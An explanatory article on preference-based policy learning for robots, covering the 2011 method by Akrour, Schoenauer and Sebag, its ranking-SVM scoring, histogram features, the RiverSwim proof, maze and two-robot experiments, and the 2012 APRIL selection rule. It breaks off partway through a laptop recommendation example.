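# Teaching robots by ranking their behaviors: preference-based policy learning, APRIL and programming by feedback

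## Around 2010: robots that could be judged but not programmed

Preference-based policy learning is a method for training robots from comparisons. A robot tries something, a person says whether the attempt beat the best one so far, and a program uses the answers to estimate what the person wants and to pick the next attempt. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, computer scientists at Université Paris-Sud in France, developed it in a series of papers from 2011 to 2014. Jean-Christophe Souplet joined them for the last one. The general approach is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though Akrour (2024) notes in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that people mostly use that name for training language models.

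The work grew out of a problem with swarm robots, which are small, sometimes unreliable machines that work in large groups. *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (2011) describes an arena where a barrier separates the robots from their charging stations, and proposes that they dock into one larger body, grow legs and step over it. To dock, one robot first has to line up very precisely with another, a task that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag took up in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013). An engineer programming that robot would need to say how good each of its movements is, when all she really cares about is whether the whole group gets across. She can't easily steer it through the maneuver either, since she doesn't have its sensors or its wheels, and she may not know what a good maneuver looks like until she sees one. But she can watch two attempts and say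 which was better.

Symbrion (Symbiotic Evolutionary Robot Organisms), a European Union project that ran from February 2008 to January 2013, funded Akrour's work on the 2011 paper. Schoenauer was in charge of the share of the project held by LRI, the computer science laboratory at Paris-Sud, according to the laboratory's *SYMBRION* page. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project planned very large swarms of robots that would dock with each other, share energy and computing power, and work in places too dangerous or uncertain for people. The University of York (2008), one of the partners, described robots slightly larger than a sugar cube that might one day help to rescue earthquake victims.

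### Policies, runs and returns

A policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In the 2011 robot experiments it was a small neural network: eight infrared readings went in, and commands for speed and turning came out. The numbers inside the network, its weights, are the policy's parameters, written $\theta$. When the robot acts on one policy for a while, the result is a run, a sequence of situations or states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$

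Reinforcement learning, the standard framework for learning by trial and error, scores policies by adding up rewards. A designer writes a reward function $r(s)$ that gives a number for every state. The return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, r(s_h)\,\Big|\, s_0\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes earlier rewards count for more. The expectation averages over runs, because noise and chance make the same policy behave differently each time. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a robot that arrives at step 10 earns 0.60 and one that arrives at step 20 earns 0.36.

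Many reinforcement learning algorithms look for the best policy indirectly. They estimate each state's value, which is the reward still to come from that state, and then choose actions that lead to valuable states. This relies on the state containing everything about the past that matters for the next decision, a condition that simple robots easily violate. The infrared sensors in Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) had a range of 6 cm, so they gave much the same readings everywhere far from a wall.

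Direct policy search looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ with the highest return, $\theta^* = \arg\max J(\theta)$, without using state values. How to search depends on what one knows about $J$. If there is a formula for $J$, one can follow its gradient. If a computer can only evaluate $J$ for one setting of the parameters at a time, as with a program that plays Tetris, one has to try settings and compare them. If nobody can write $J$ down, as in the work covered here, the learner has to estimate it from whatever evidence it can get.

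For trying out settings, the 2011 system used a (1+λ) evolution strategy:

1. Take one parent policy $\theta$.
2. Make λ mutants by adding Gaussian random noise to the parent's parameters.
3. Run the robot with each mutant and score the run.
4. Keep the best of the parent and the mutants as the next parent, and repeat.

Akrour and colleagues set λ to 7. They multiplied the variance of the noise by 1.5 after every improvement and by $1.5^{-1/4}$ after every failure. One success cancels four failures, so the search widens when more than one generation in five brings progress and narrows when fewer do. The difficulty is in step 3, because fifty generations need 350 scored runs. That is easy for a computer with a reward function, but a lot of work for a person who has to time each run with a stopwatch and carry the robot back to the start.

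### Rewards, human demonstrations, and what they ask of a person

Reward functions are hard to write. In the slides *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (2013), Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer give the example of a robot that is rewarded only for finding a treasure. It has nothing to learn from until it reaches the treasure by chance. The usual fix is to add smaller rewards along the way, but then the designer has to balance them against each other. Akrour points out that slight changes in the rewards can change the behavior a great deal, so tuning them often becomes trial and error. An optimizer can also score highly in ways the designer never wanted, a risk that *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) still raises for swarms.

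The alternative is demonstration, where a person performs the task and the robot learns from the recording. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains a model to predict the person's action from the state. But one error can take the robot into a state the person never reached, so the recording has no example of what to do there.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the recording to recover a reward function and then trains the robot on that. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) set out an early version, apprenticeship learning, in *Show me what you want*. Someone first picks features $\phi(s)$ that describe a state, and the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The weights then come out of the expectation:

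$$J(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h} \gamma^h \phi(s_h)\right].$$

So a policy's return depends only on its discounted total for each feature. The algorithm starts from a random policy and looks for weights that separate the person's totals from those of every policy tried so far. It trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds that policy's totals to those of the earlier policies and repeats, typically until the robot's totals come close to the person's.

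This is less demanding than writing a reward function, but the person must still perform the task well, ideally with a body like the robot's. Someone also has to know which features matter (for a car, say, its speed and how often it leaves the road). Every round involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which normally requires a simulator or some other model of the robot's world. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) orders the options by the expertise they require, from most to least: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the robot's own attempt, and ranking two attempts.

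In 2011 Akrour and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on simulators with swarms: the computation needed grows faster than the size of the swarm, and manufacturing tolerances make supposedly identical robots behave differently. Symbrion's robots also differed by design. In *Multi-Robot Organisms*, Kernbach, Scholz and colleagues (2011) describe tracked scouts that drive at 12.5 cm per second, sturdier "backbone" robots that drive at 6 cm per second, and wheeled carriers that reach 31 cm per second.

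The bigger problem is that the designer usually doesn't know the target behavior. She knows what the swarm should achieve and has to work back to what each robot should do. As a result, Sebag and colleagues wrote in their slides, there are "no demonstrations in swarm robotics."

That was too strong as a permanent rule, though it held up for a long time. According to Gharbi and colleagues, every earlier method for teaching swarms by demonstration needed robots that could already do the task. Their own way round this was to have a user show only where the robots should end up. With five example layouts per mission for a swarm of 20 robots, the method did about as well in simulation, on four missions, as two methods that had the true objective function. It also used 50 rounds of 10,000 simulated runs each. So human demonstrations can work for a swarm if the goal is an arrangement in space and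 a good simulator is at hand, and the simulator was exactly what Akrour and colleagues hoped to do without. (Their 2011 experiments did run in a simulator, with at most two robots, but there it stood in for the physical arena.)

### Turning comparisons into a score

When the only input is a list of answers of the form "this run was better than that one", learning to rank, a branch of machine learning, can turn that list into a scoring function. Each run becomes a vector $u$ of numbers, and its score is a weighted sum $w \cdot u$. An answer that run A beat run B becomes a constraint on the weights, $w \cdot u_A > w \cdot u_B$.

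Take two features, the share of time a robot spends next to its partner and the share it spends stuck against a wall:

| Run | Next to partner | Against wall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The person prefers A to B, which means $0.4w_1 + 0.2w_2 > 0$. She then prefers C to A, which means $-0.1w_1 - 0.3w_2 > 0$. The two answers imply that $w_1$ is positive, and if we set it to 1, $w_2$ must lie between −2 and −1/3. Her comparisons therefore show that being near the partner is good and being stuck is bad, without her having to state either.

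Many weights still fit, so the learner needs a rule for picking one. The ranking support vector machine, which Akrour and colleagues used in 2011, solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot(u_i^{+} - u_i^{-}) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where $u_i^{+}$ is the winner of comparison $i$ and $u_i^{-}$ the loser. It asks for the smallest weights that put every winner at least one point ahead. The slack $\xi_i$ lets an answer miss that margin, at a price set by $C$. In the example, with no slack, the solution is $w = (5, -5)$. B scores 0.5, A scores 1.5 and C scores 2.5.

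Run D, which the person has not seen, also scores 2.5. It spends more time near the partner than C does but also more time stuck, and her answers so far don't show which matters more. Showing her D would partly resolve this. A run that scored higher than C under every remaining set of weights would be worth finding, but her judgment of it would add no information about the weights.

### Brochu's image galleries

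Researchers in computer graphics had already worked on choosing what to show next. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007), Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh consider an artist who wants a surface to look right but can adjust it only with sliders that have names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient". The artist knows the right look on sight but can't translate it into slider positions. Their program shows two images, the artist chooses the better one, and the program uses that choice to fit a model of the artist's taste and pick what to show next. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first study of this kind of loop. Sebag's slides *Programmation* (2015) list earlier related work, Herdy's 1996 study on optimizing the taste of coffee.

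Brochu and colleagues asked for comparisons because people who rate things on a numerical scale tend to drift, using the scale differently as the session goes on. They assumed that every slider setting $x$ has a hidden value $f(x)$, and that each judgment adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to it. The chance that a person prefers $r$ to $c$ is then

$$P(r \succ c) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(r) - f(c)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

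with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Near-equals come out close to a coin toss. For $f$ they used a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby settings have similar values and which gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for settings no one has tried.

The program chooses the setting $x$ for the next image by maximizing the expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, f(x) - \mu_{\max})]$, where $f(x)$ is the value of the setting to the artist and $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest predicted value so far. A setting can have a high expected improvement because its predicted value is high or because the prediction is uncertain. The program does not try to learn the artist's taste in regions the artist will never want.

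Expected improvement worked best in a small user study. Five people looked for a given target image among 38 materials, with 50 trials for each method. They needed 8.56 clicks on average with expected improvement, 17.87 when the program picked the image it was most uncertain about, and 18.40 with a randomized spread of images. Matching a picture on the screen is easier than matching an idea in one's head, so the difference between the methods matters more than the absolute number of clicks. On artificial test functions with two and four parameters, the method also found the optimum within 50 queries. It didn't with six parameters, and Brochu and colleagues thought that more than 50 queries would be too many to ask of a real user.

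A neural network policy can have thousands of parameters, but Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explain in *APRIL* that the main difficulty is that a tiny change in the weights can produce an arbitrarily large change in behavior. If a small change to one weight makes the robot turn left at the first obstacle instead of right, it may spend the rest of the run in another part of the arena. A Gaussian process over the weights would assume that these two policies deserve similar scores.

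The score should depend on behavior because that is what the person judges. But the algorithm has to search over parameters, and without a simulator, the only way to find out what behavior a set of parameters produces is to run the robot. So the 2011 algorithm has the robot try many policies without the person watching, then shows the person only the most promising one.

### The shared loop

Akrour and colleagues changed nearly every component of their systems between 2011 and 2014, but the systems all follow the same loop. The evaluator may be a person or, in many of the experiments, a program standing in for one.

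1. **Show.** The robot carries out a policy in front of the evaluator. This run is a demonstration, and here the robot is the one giving it.
2. **Compare.** The evaluator says whether it beat the best demonstration so far. Each such request is a query.
3. **Fit.** The learner updates its estimate of the weights $w$ to take account of the answer.
4. **Choose.** The learner searches for the next policy to show, trading off a high estimated score against what the answer would reveal. From 2012 on, a criterion called expected utility of selection handles that trade.

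A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and the evaluator may have to watch a long run from start to finish to give it. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues thought the method would have to work with only a few dozen to a couple of hundred answers.

Some of the answers will be wrong. People make mistakes when two demonstrations are nearly equal, which happens more often as the robot improves, and also early on, when both are very poor. If the person in the example above had mistakenly preferred A to C, the second constraint would flip and $w_2$ could be anything above −1/3. The learner might then search for runs in which the robot spends its time stuck against a wall.

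## 2011: preference-based policy learning

Akrour and colleagues presented the first complete version of this loop, preference-based policy learning, at the European Conference on Machine Learning in 2011. Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and two colleagues published a related method in the same proceedings. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2014), Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues credit the two papers with introducing the idea simultaneously and independently.

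Cheng's method compares actions by having the agent try each one available in a given state, continue to the end of the run, and learn which action led to the better outcome. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists a later version among the methods that must be able to start the agent from any state, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a small robot in an arena. Akrour and colleagues compared whole runs instead, so the robot only has to start from the beginning.

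Their algorithm follows the four steps of the loop above. Each demonstration lasts a fixed number of time steps $H$, and the program keeps every demonstrated policy $\pi_t$ in an archive. It fits a scoring function, called the policy return estimate $J_t$, to the evaluator's rankings. To choose the next demonstration, the program adds to $J_t$ a bonus for unfamiliar behavior.

The 2011 paper has a constraint for every pair of demonstrations in the archive, $t(t-1)/2$ after $t$ demonstrations, so the evaluator has to rank them all. A year later, Akrour and colleagues wrote that in the same method the evaluator only has to judge whether the new demonstration beats the previous best. A full ranking takes more comparisons. Placing a new run in a sorted list of 38 takes up to six yes-or-no comparisons with binary search, and sorting 39 runs this way takes up to 171, although the evaluator only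 has to watch each run once if she remembers them.

### From a log to a histogram

The program has to use the robot's log to describe each run by a vector, because without a simulator or an overhead camera it can't measure how far the robot is from the goal, a wall or another robot. At every time step $h$, the robot logs its sensor readings and motor commands as a vector $x_h$.

Akrour and colleagues compressed the log with ε-clustering, a method simple enough for a robot with little memory. The program keeps a list of sensorimotor states, which is empty at first. It compares each new vector $x_h$ with every state $s_i$ on the list and takes the largest difference in any single reading, written $\lVert x_h - s_i\rVert_\infty$. If that difference is greater than ε for every state on the list, $x_h$ becomes a new state. The list carries over from one run to the next. The behavioral representation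 of a policy is then the share of time steps that its run spent near each state:

$$\mu_\pi[i] = \frac{\left|\{h : \lVert x_h - s_i \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon\}\right|}{H}.$$

Suppose a robot has only two readings, both between 0 and 1. The first comes from a front sensor and rises as a wall gets closer, and the second is the robot's forward speed. With ε set to 0.45, as in the experiments, a run of ten steps might go as follows.

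| Steps | Front sensor | Speed | Comparison with the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | list empty | new state $s_1$ |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 from $s_1$ | counts toward $s_1$ |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 from $s_1$ | new state $s_2$ |
| 7–8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 from $s_1$, 0.6 from $s_2$ | new state $s_3$ |
| 9–10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 from $s_3$ | counts toward $s_3$ |

The robot crosses open ground, approaches a wall and then creeps along in front of it. Its histogram is $\mu_A = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4)$. In a second run, the robot drives at full speed for seven steps and then slows to 0.2 with no wall in sight. The last three readings are far from all three states, so they create a new state, $s_4$, and the histogram is $\mu_B = (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3)$. The program can compare the two runs by adding a zero to the first histogram, $\mu_A = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0)$, which is correct because the robot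 was never in $s_4$ during the first run.

As printed, the formula would count a reading of (0.3, 0.9) toward both $s_1$ and $s_2$, because it lies within 0.45 of each. But the 2012 paper describes shares that add up to 1, which implies that each time step counts toward only one state.

A person picks the sensors and the value of ε, and the clustering then produces the features without any information about the task. Busa-Fekete and colleagues write that the feature vector captures "important background knowledge about the task". That description fits the features people usually choose for inverse reinforcement learning, such as a car's speed, but it overstates how much task knowledge goes into the features here.

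Learning the score directly on the neural network's 121 weights, the obvious alternative, has three problems. As noted earlier, a tiny change in the weights can change the behavior completely. Using a linear score also means assuming that raising a given weight always helps or always hurts, whatever the other weights are. Finally, if two hidden neurons swap places along with all their connections, the robot behaves exactly as before, but the weight vector changes and so, in general, does its score. With histograms, policies that behave alike get similar scores however their networks are built.

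The histogram depends on where the robot starts. Akrour and colleagues suggested leaving out the first part of each run to reduce this effect.

### Fitting the score

Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_t$ be the histograms of all demonstrations so far, ordered from worst to best. The policy return estimate is $J_t(\mu) = w_t \cdot \mu$, with one weight for each sensorimotor state. The weights come from the ranking support vector machine described earlier, now with one constraint per pair of demonstrations. They minimize $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i>j}\xi_{ij}$ subject to $w\cdot\mu_i - w\cdot\mu_j \ge 1-\xi_{ij}$ for all $i>j$. Without the required margin of 1, the optimization could shrink all the weights almost to zero and still order every pair correctly.

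If the evaluator prefers run B to run A, there is a single constraint, which depends only on the difference between the two histograms, $\mu_B - \mu_A = (0.2, -0.1, -0.4, 0.3)$. With $C = 1$, as in the experiments, the solution $w$ equals this difference. Driving in the open gets a positive weight and creeping along the wall gets the most negative one. Run B scores 0.23 and run A scores −0.07, so the estimate ranks them correctly. The gap is 0.3, and the slack makes up the other 0.7 of the full margin of 1. Larger weights could achieve the full margin, but they would raise the objective being minimized from 0.85 to 1.67.

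Wirth and colleagues write the loss for a comparison as $\max(0, 1-d)$, where $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is zero when the winner leads by at least one point. It rises linearly as the lead shrinks, and keeps rising if the estimated scores put the loser ahead. The slack variables therefore allow a solution even when answers contradict each other, but the model doesn't represent how likely an answer is to be wrong.

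A state that the robot has not yet visited in any demonstration gets a weight of 0. Every histogram in the archive has a zero at that position, so the weight has no effect on any constraint, while any value other than 0 would add to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Visiting a new state therefore adds nothing to $J_t$ and can even lower it. The shares in a histogram add up to 1, so time spent in a new state reduces the time spent in familiar ones, and the score drops if those have positive weights.

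The weights and the values in standard reinforcement learning both attach a number to each state, but they change differently as the robot learns. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ measures the reward still to come, and Akrour and colleagues point out that an estimate of it can only go up as the robot finds better policies. The weight $w_t[i]$ reflects whether time in state $s_i$ distinguishes the better demonstrations from the worse ones, so it can also go down. For example, following a wall may have a high weight while the other demonstrations just spin on the spot, then lose it once every demonstration follows walls and the best ones leave them at the right moment.

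If all runs have the same length, $w$ works more like a reward. A run's score is then the weight of the robot's state, averaged over all time steps. Wirth and colleagues caution that the share of time spent in each state also depends on the length of the run, so $w$ is not equivalent to a reward when runs differ in length.

The score uses only the robot's own log, so the robot can calculate it on board and rate its own runs with nobody watching. It doesn't depend on the network, so a different kind of controller could also use it. Akrour and colleagues called it an embedded "system of values" and hoped that a robot might later use it to adjust its policy as its motors wore out.

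### Choosing what to show next

To maximize $J_t$, the program uses the evolution strategy described earlier, starting from the current best policy. It can't follow the gradient of $J_t$ over the network weights or use Brochu's expected improvement, because the robot has to run a policy to see how it behaves. In the maze, the search ran for ten generations of seven mutants between demonstrations, so the robot tried about 70 policies for each one the evaluator saw and judged. The search stops after a fixed number of generations, even if it hasn't found the maximum. Wirth and colleagues explain that this helps because early estimates are often wrong, and optimizing them fully would waste robot runs that the program could have directed better after a new answer from the evaluator.

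The search maximizes

$$F(\mu) = J_t(\mu) + \alpha_t E_t(\mu), \qquad E_t(\mu) = \min_{\mu_u \in \Pi_t} \Delta(\mu, \mu_u), \qquad \alpha_t > 0.$$

$\Pi_t$ is the archive and $\Delta$ measures how different two runs are, so $E_t$ is the distance to the most similar demonstration. To find $\Delta$, the program counts the states that only the first run visited ($a$), those that only the second visited ($b$), and those that both visited ($c$):

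$$\Delta(\mu, \mu') = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Runs A and B from the example share only $s_1$. A also visited $s_2$ and $s_3$, and B also visited $s_4$, so $\Delta = (2+1-1)/(\sqrt3\,\sqrt2) \approx 0.82$. $\Delta$ is −1, its minimum, when two runs visited exactly the same states, and at least 2 when they have no states in common.

The measure ignores how long the robot spent in each state, so a robot that touches a wall once and one that stays against it for most of the run may count as identical. It also favors pairs of runs in which one visits far more states than the other. For two runs with no states in common, $\Delta$ is 10.1 if one visits a single state and the other visits 100, but 2 if each visits 100. A robot that sits still in an unusual spot can therefore look extremely diverse.

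The weight $\alpha_t$ changes from round to round:

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} c\,\alpha_{t-1} & \text{if the latest demonstration was an improvement,}\\ c^{-1/p}\,\alpha_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad c>1.$$

(This $c$ is a constant, unrelated to the count of shared states.) With $c = 2$ and $p = 4$, one success doubles $\alpha$, and four failures undo the doubling. In general, $p$ failures cancel one success. The rule has the same form as the one that adjusts the size of the mutations, and the reasoning is similar. The robot can show stranger behavior when demonstrations often succeed, but goes back to behavior that the evaluator is known to like when they keep failing. Akrour and colleagues tuned $p$ by experiment.

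A fixed $\alpha$ would be hard to choose because $J_t$ changes scale as the evaluator gives more answers, while $E_t$ does not depend on her preferences. $E_t$ rewards any unfamiliar behavior, including behavior she would obviously reject. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues called the weighted sum a heuristic and replaced it with a criterion that accounts for how useful her answer would be.

The first comparison needs a different rule because there is no score yet. Most networks with random weights do something dull, like turning in circles, and choosing between two such runs is hard and doesn't teach the program much. The program therefore starts with the policy, out of a generated set, whose histogram has the highest entropy, $-\sum_i \mu[i]\log\mu[i]$, which is large when a run spreads its time evenly over many states. Run A has an entropy of 0.94 and run B 0.61, so A would go first. The second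 policy is the one with the greatest $\Delta$ from the first. Neither rule helps in an empty arena, where the robot's readings never change and every run has the same histogram.

### A proof on a chain of states

Akrour and colleagues proved that the method makes progress on RiverSwim, an artificial problem with $N$ states in a row. The robot starts in state 1, and its goal is to reach state $N$. A policy specifies "left" or "right" for each state. Only the first "left", in state $\ell$, matters, because the robot never gets past it. The behavioral representation is a vector with ones in positions 1 to $\ell$ and zeros elsewhere, so it records which states the robot visited but not the share of time it spent in each. The evaluator always prefers the policy with the larger $\ell$.

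In this problem the weights have an exact formula. Take two demonstrations that are neighbors in the ranking, with endpoints $\ell_i < \ell_{i+1}$. Their vectors differ only in positions $\ell_i+1$ to $\ell_{i+1}$, so the constraint says that the weights at those positions must add up to at least 1. The cheapest way to do that, in terms of squared weights, is to divide the 1 evenly:

$$w[k] = \frac{1}{\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i} \quad\text{for } \ell_i < k \le \ell_{i+1}.$$

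Every other weight is 0. These values also satisfy the constraints for demonstrations further apart in the ranking, and when $C$ is at least 1, allowing slack would not improve the objective.

Say that $N = 10$ and the evaluator has seen policies that stop at states 2, 5 and 6. Then $w[3] = w[4] = w[5] = 1/3$ and $w[6] = 1$, and the three policies score 0, 1 and 2. In general the weights add up to $t-1$, which is also the score of the best demonstration. (The paper prints $t$ here, although its own formula gives $t-1$. The argument works either way.)

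For the method to make progress, the search has to come up with a better policy. The search in the proof takes the best policy so far and flips each of its $N$ choices with probability $1/N$. To get further, it has to flip the "left" at position $\ell$ and leave the $\ell-1$ choices before it alone. The probability of this is

$$\frac1N\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{\ell-1} \ \ge\ \frac1N\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-1} \ >\ \frac{1}{eN}.$$

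With ten states, the chance is at least 1 in 27 for each new policy. If the action in the next state is already "right", the same flip takes the robot further than one step.

The program then has to choose this policy for the next demonstration, and $J_t$ alone isn't enough for that. A policy that stops at state 7 scores 2 in the example, the same as the one that stops at 6, because no demonstration has visited state 7 and its weight is 0. The diversity term breaks the tie. For two policies with endpoints $\ell$ and $\ell'$,

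$$\Delta = \frac{|\ell-\ell'| - \min(\ell,\ell')}{\sqrt{\ell\,\ell'}}.$$

This is −1 when the endpoints are equal and rises as they move apart, so $E_t = -1$ for everything in the archive and $E_t > -1$ for any new endpoint. The policy that stops at 7 has $E_t \approx -0.77$, so its total is $F = 2 - 0.77\alpha$. This is higher than the current best's $2 - \alpha$ for any positive $\alpha$. Policies that go further have even higher totals.

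A new policy that stops early could also be chosen for its diversity, which is why the proof needs $\alpha$ to be small enough. For example, a policy that goes left in state 1 never leaves the start. It has $J_t = 0$ and $E_t = 0$, so its total is 0 for any $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above about 2.6, that total is higher than $2 - 0.77\alpha$, and the evaluator would have to watch this policy. Every such failure lowers $\alpha$, so the rule should eventually make it small enough, but each failure uses up a demonstration.

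The bound of $1/(eN)$ therefore applies to the number of policies the robot has to generate. It doesn't limit the number the evaluator has to judge, which the method was meant to reduce. The proof also assumes that she always answers correctly. RiverSwim suits the representation perfectly because every additional state is a step toward the goal and no two states look alike, but neither is true in a real arena. The result mainly shows that the score and the diversity term can work together, with the score keeping the progress made so far and the diversity term pushing the robot one step beyond it.

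### A grid, a maze and two robots

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and averaged the results over 41 runs of each experiment. They used Roborobo, a publicly available simulator, in which a robot drives around an arena of 6.4 square meters. The evaluator was also simulated and never gave a wrong answer. It compared runs using the robots' actual positions, much as a person watching from above would, while the learner had only the robots' own readings.

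They compared the method with two others. In the first, called Expert-Only, the simulated evaluator judged every policy that the evolution strategy produced, without using a learned score. The second was novelty search, a method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley that ignores preferences and always picks the candidate least like its nearest neighbors in the archive.

The grid was a two-dimensional version of RiverSwim with 4×4 cells. The robot started in the lower left corner and had 16 moves to reach the upper right corner and stay there. There were $4^{16}$ policies, about 4.3 billion, but only 6,334 distinguishable histograms. The program could check all of these histograms, so this experiment tested scoring and selection without the evolutionary search.

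Novelty search found its first optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, while preference-based policy learning took about 30. With only 16 cells to visit, a robot that keeps looking for something new soon reaches the far corner. But novelty search doesn't account for how good a policy is. In the first 100 demonstrations it found two optimal policies on average, compared with about 25 for the preference-based method. The diversity term was also important to the preference-based results here.

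In the maze, the robot had 2,000 time steps to get from one end to the other, about twice as many as an ideal robot would need. The evaluator preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and called a tie if the difference was less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. Because the infrared sensors have a short range, the start and the goal can belong to the same sensorimotor state, so no single state's weight can identify the goal. The score therefore has to depend on the mix of states a robot encounters when it gets through the maze.

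The preference-based learner reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, while Expert-Only needed 140. The paper reports this as a speed-up of about 3, although the ratio is closer to 3.6. In their slides, Sebag and colleagues put the reduction at three quarters. They attributed it to the robot discarding most of the poor policies itself, so that the evaluator never has to watch them. Novelty search did worse than Expert-Only. One likely reason is that a robot in open space gets no new sensor readings however far it drives, so exploring the maze doesn't necessarily count as novel.

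The third task was closer to swarm robotics. Two robots used the same policy and had to explore an arena together. The hidden score counted the 25-by-25-unit tiles that either robot explored while the two were less than 100 units apart. The robots started in different random positions, and with most policies they wandered and rarely met. Their sensor readings were nearly the same for another robot as for a wall, so no reading indicated that the partner was near, even though the score depended on the distance between them.

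This task has no finish line, so the learner was compared with Expert-Only on how many demonstrations it needed to reach a similar level of performance. It needed about a tenth as many. Novelty search was slightly but significantly worse than Expert-Only. The speed-up is larger than in the maze, perhaps because so many policies are useless in this task. An evaluator who has to judge them all wastes most of her time, while a rough score is enough to reject the majority.

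The researchers also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The most informative version learned its score on the 121 network weights instead of on behavior. It used the same ranking method and the same answers in the maze, but barely learned anything and was no faster than Expert-Only. A learned score therefore saves the evaluator work only if it is based on behavior.

Choosing the first two policies for variety made little difference. In the maze, a version that began with random policies caught up after the first few demonstrations. It caught up just as quickly in the two-robot task, and Akrour and colleagues thought the more careful start might even do harm eventually.

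These experiments show that a score learned from rankings can guide a search, at least when the rankings are correct. They don't test whether people can provide such rankings. A person watching two robots explore an arena would have trouble counting tiles and would probably contradict herself occasionally. The baseline, Expert-Only, is also modest, because it uses past answers only to remember the best policy. A large gain over it shows that learning from the answers helps, but not that this is the best way to learn from them.

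### The limits of the histogram

Akrour and colleagues considered the number of sensorimotor states the main limitation. If the readings vary in $b'$ independent ways, covering them takes roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{b'}$ states. Halving ε can then multiply the number of states by 8 when $b' = 3$ and by about 1,000 when $b' = 10$. A real robot visits only some of these combinations. With ε at 0.45, the experiments stayed below 1,000 states, which still left many weights to estimate from a few dozen demonstrations.

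A larger ε gives fewer states but merges situations that the evaluator would want to keep apart. A robot that has to line up precisely with another before docking might need fine distinctions at close range and hardly any elsewhere. The authors planned to vary the level of detail by region with quad-trees, which split a space into smaller cells only where necessary.

The histogram also discards the order of events. A robot that backs away from its partner and then docks spends the same share of time in each state as one that docks and then backs away. The evaluator would count only the first as a success, but the program would have to give both the same score.

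The other acknowledged limitation is that the evaluator judges a run as a whole. A robot might cross most of the maze well and then get stuck in a corner for the last 500 steps. If the evaluator ranks that run low, the program gets one judgment for all 2,000 time steps, with nothing to show that she objected only to the end. It will lower the weights of the good part as well, unless other demonstrations happen to show the difference. Akrour and colleagues suggested treating this as a multiple-instance problem, where a label applies to a group of items and the algorithm has to identify which of them account for it. They still listed this as future work a year later in the paper on APRIL.

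## 2012: choosing the next demonstration by its expected utility of selection

The 2011 program's bonus for unfamiliar behavior ignored how useful the evaluator's answer would be. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues presented APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), which changes only how the program chooses the next demonstration. They took the new selection rule from research on recommender systems, which suggest products to customers.

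### Recommending and asking with the same set

A website may show a customer a few laptops both to offer her something she likes and may buy, and to learn from her choice what she wants. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that under very general assumptions the best set for the first purpose is also the best for the second.

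Their model is close to the one in the robot papers. Each item is a vector $u$ of features, the customer has hidden weights $w$, and the item is worth $w \cdot u$ to her. The program doesn't know $w$, but it has a probability distribution over the possibilities. If she makes no mistakes, the value of a set $S$ as a recommendation is its expected utility of selection (EUS), the value she can expect from picking her favorite:

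$$\mathrm{EUS}(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_{u \in S}\, w \cdot u\right].$$

The value of $S$ as a question is its expected posterior utility (EPU). Here the program hears which item she picked, updates its distribution, and then recommends the best item $v$ from the whole catalog $X$:

$$\mathrm{EPU}(S) = \sum_{u \in S} P(\text{she picks } u)\, \max_{v \in X}\, \mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot v \mid \text{she picks } u\right].$$

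*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) illustrates the difference with four laptops. The customer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a traveler, who cares only about battery life.

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
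| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

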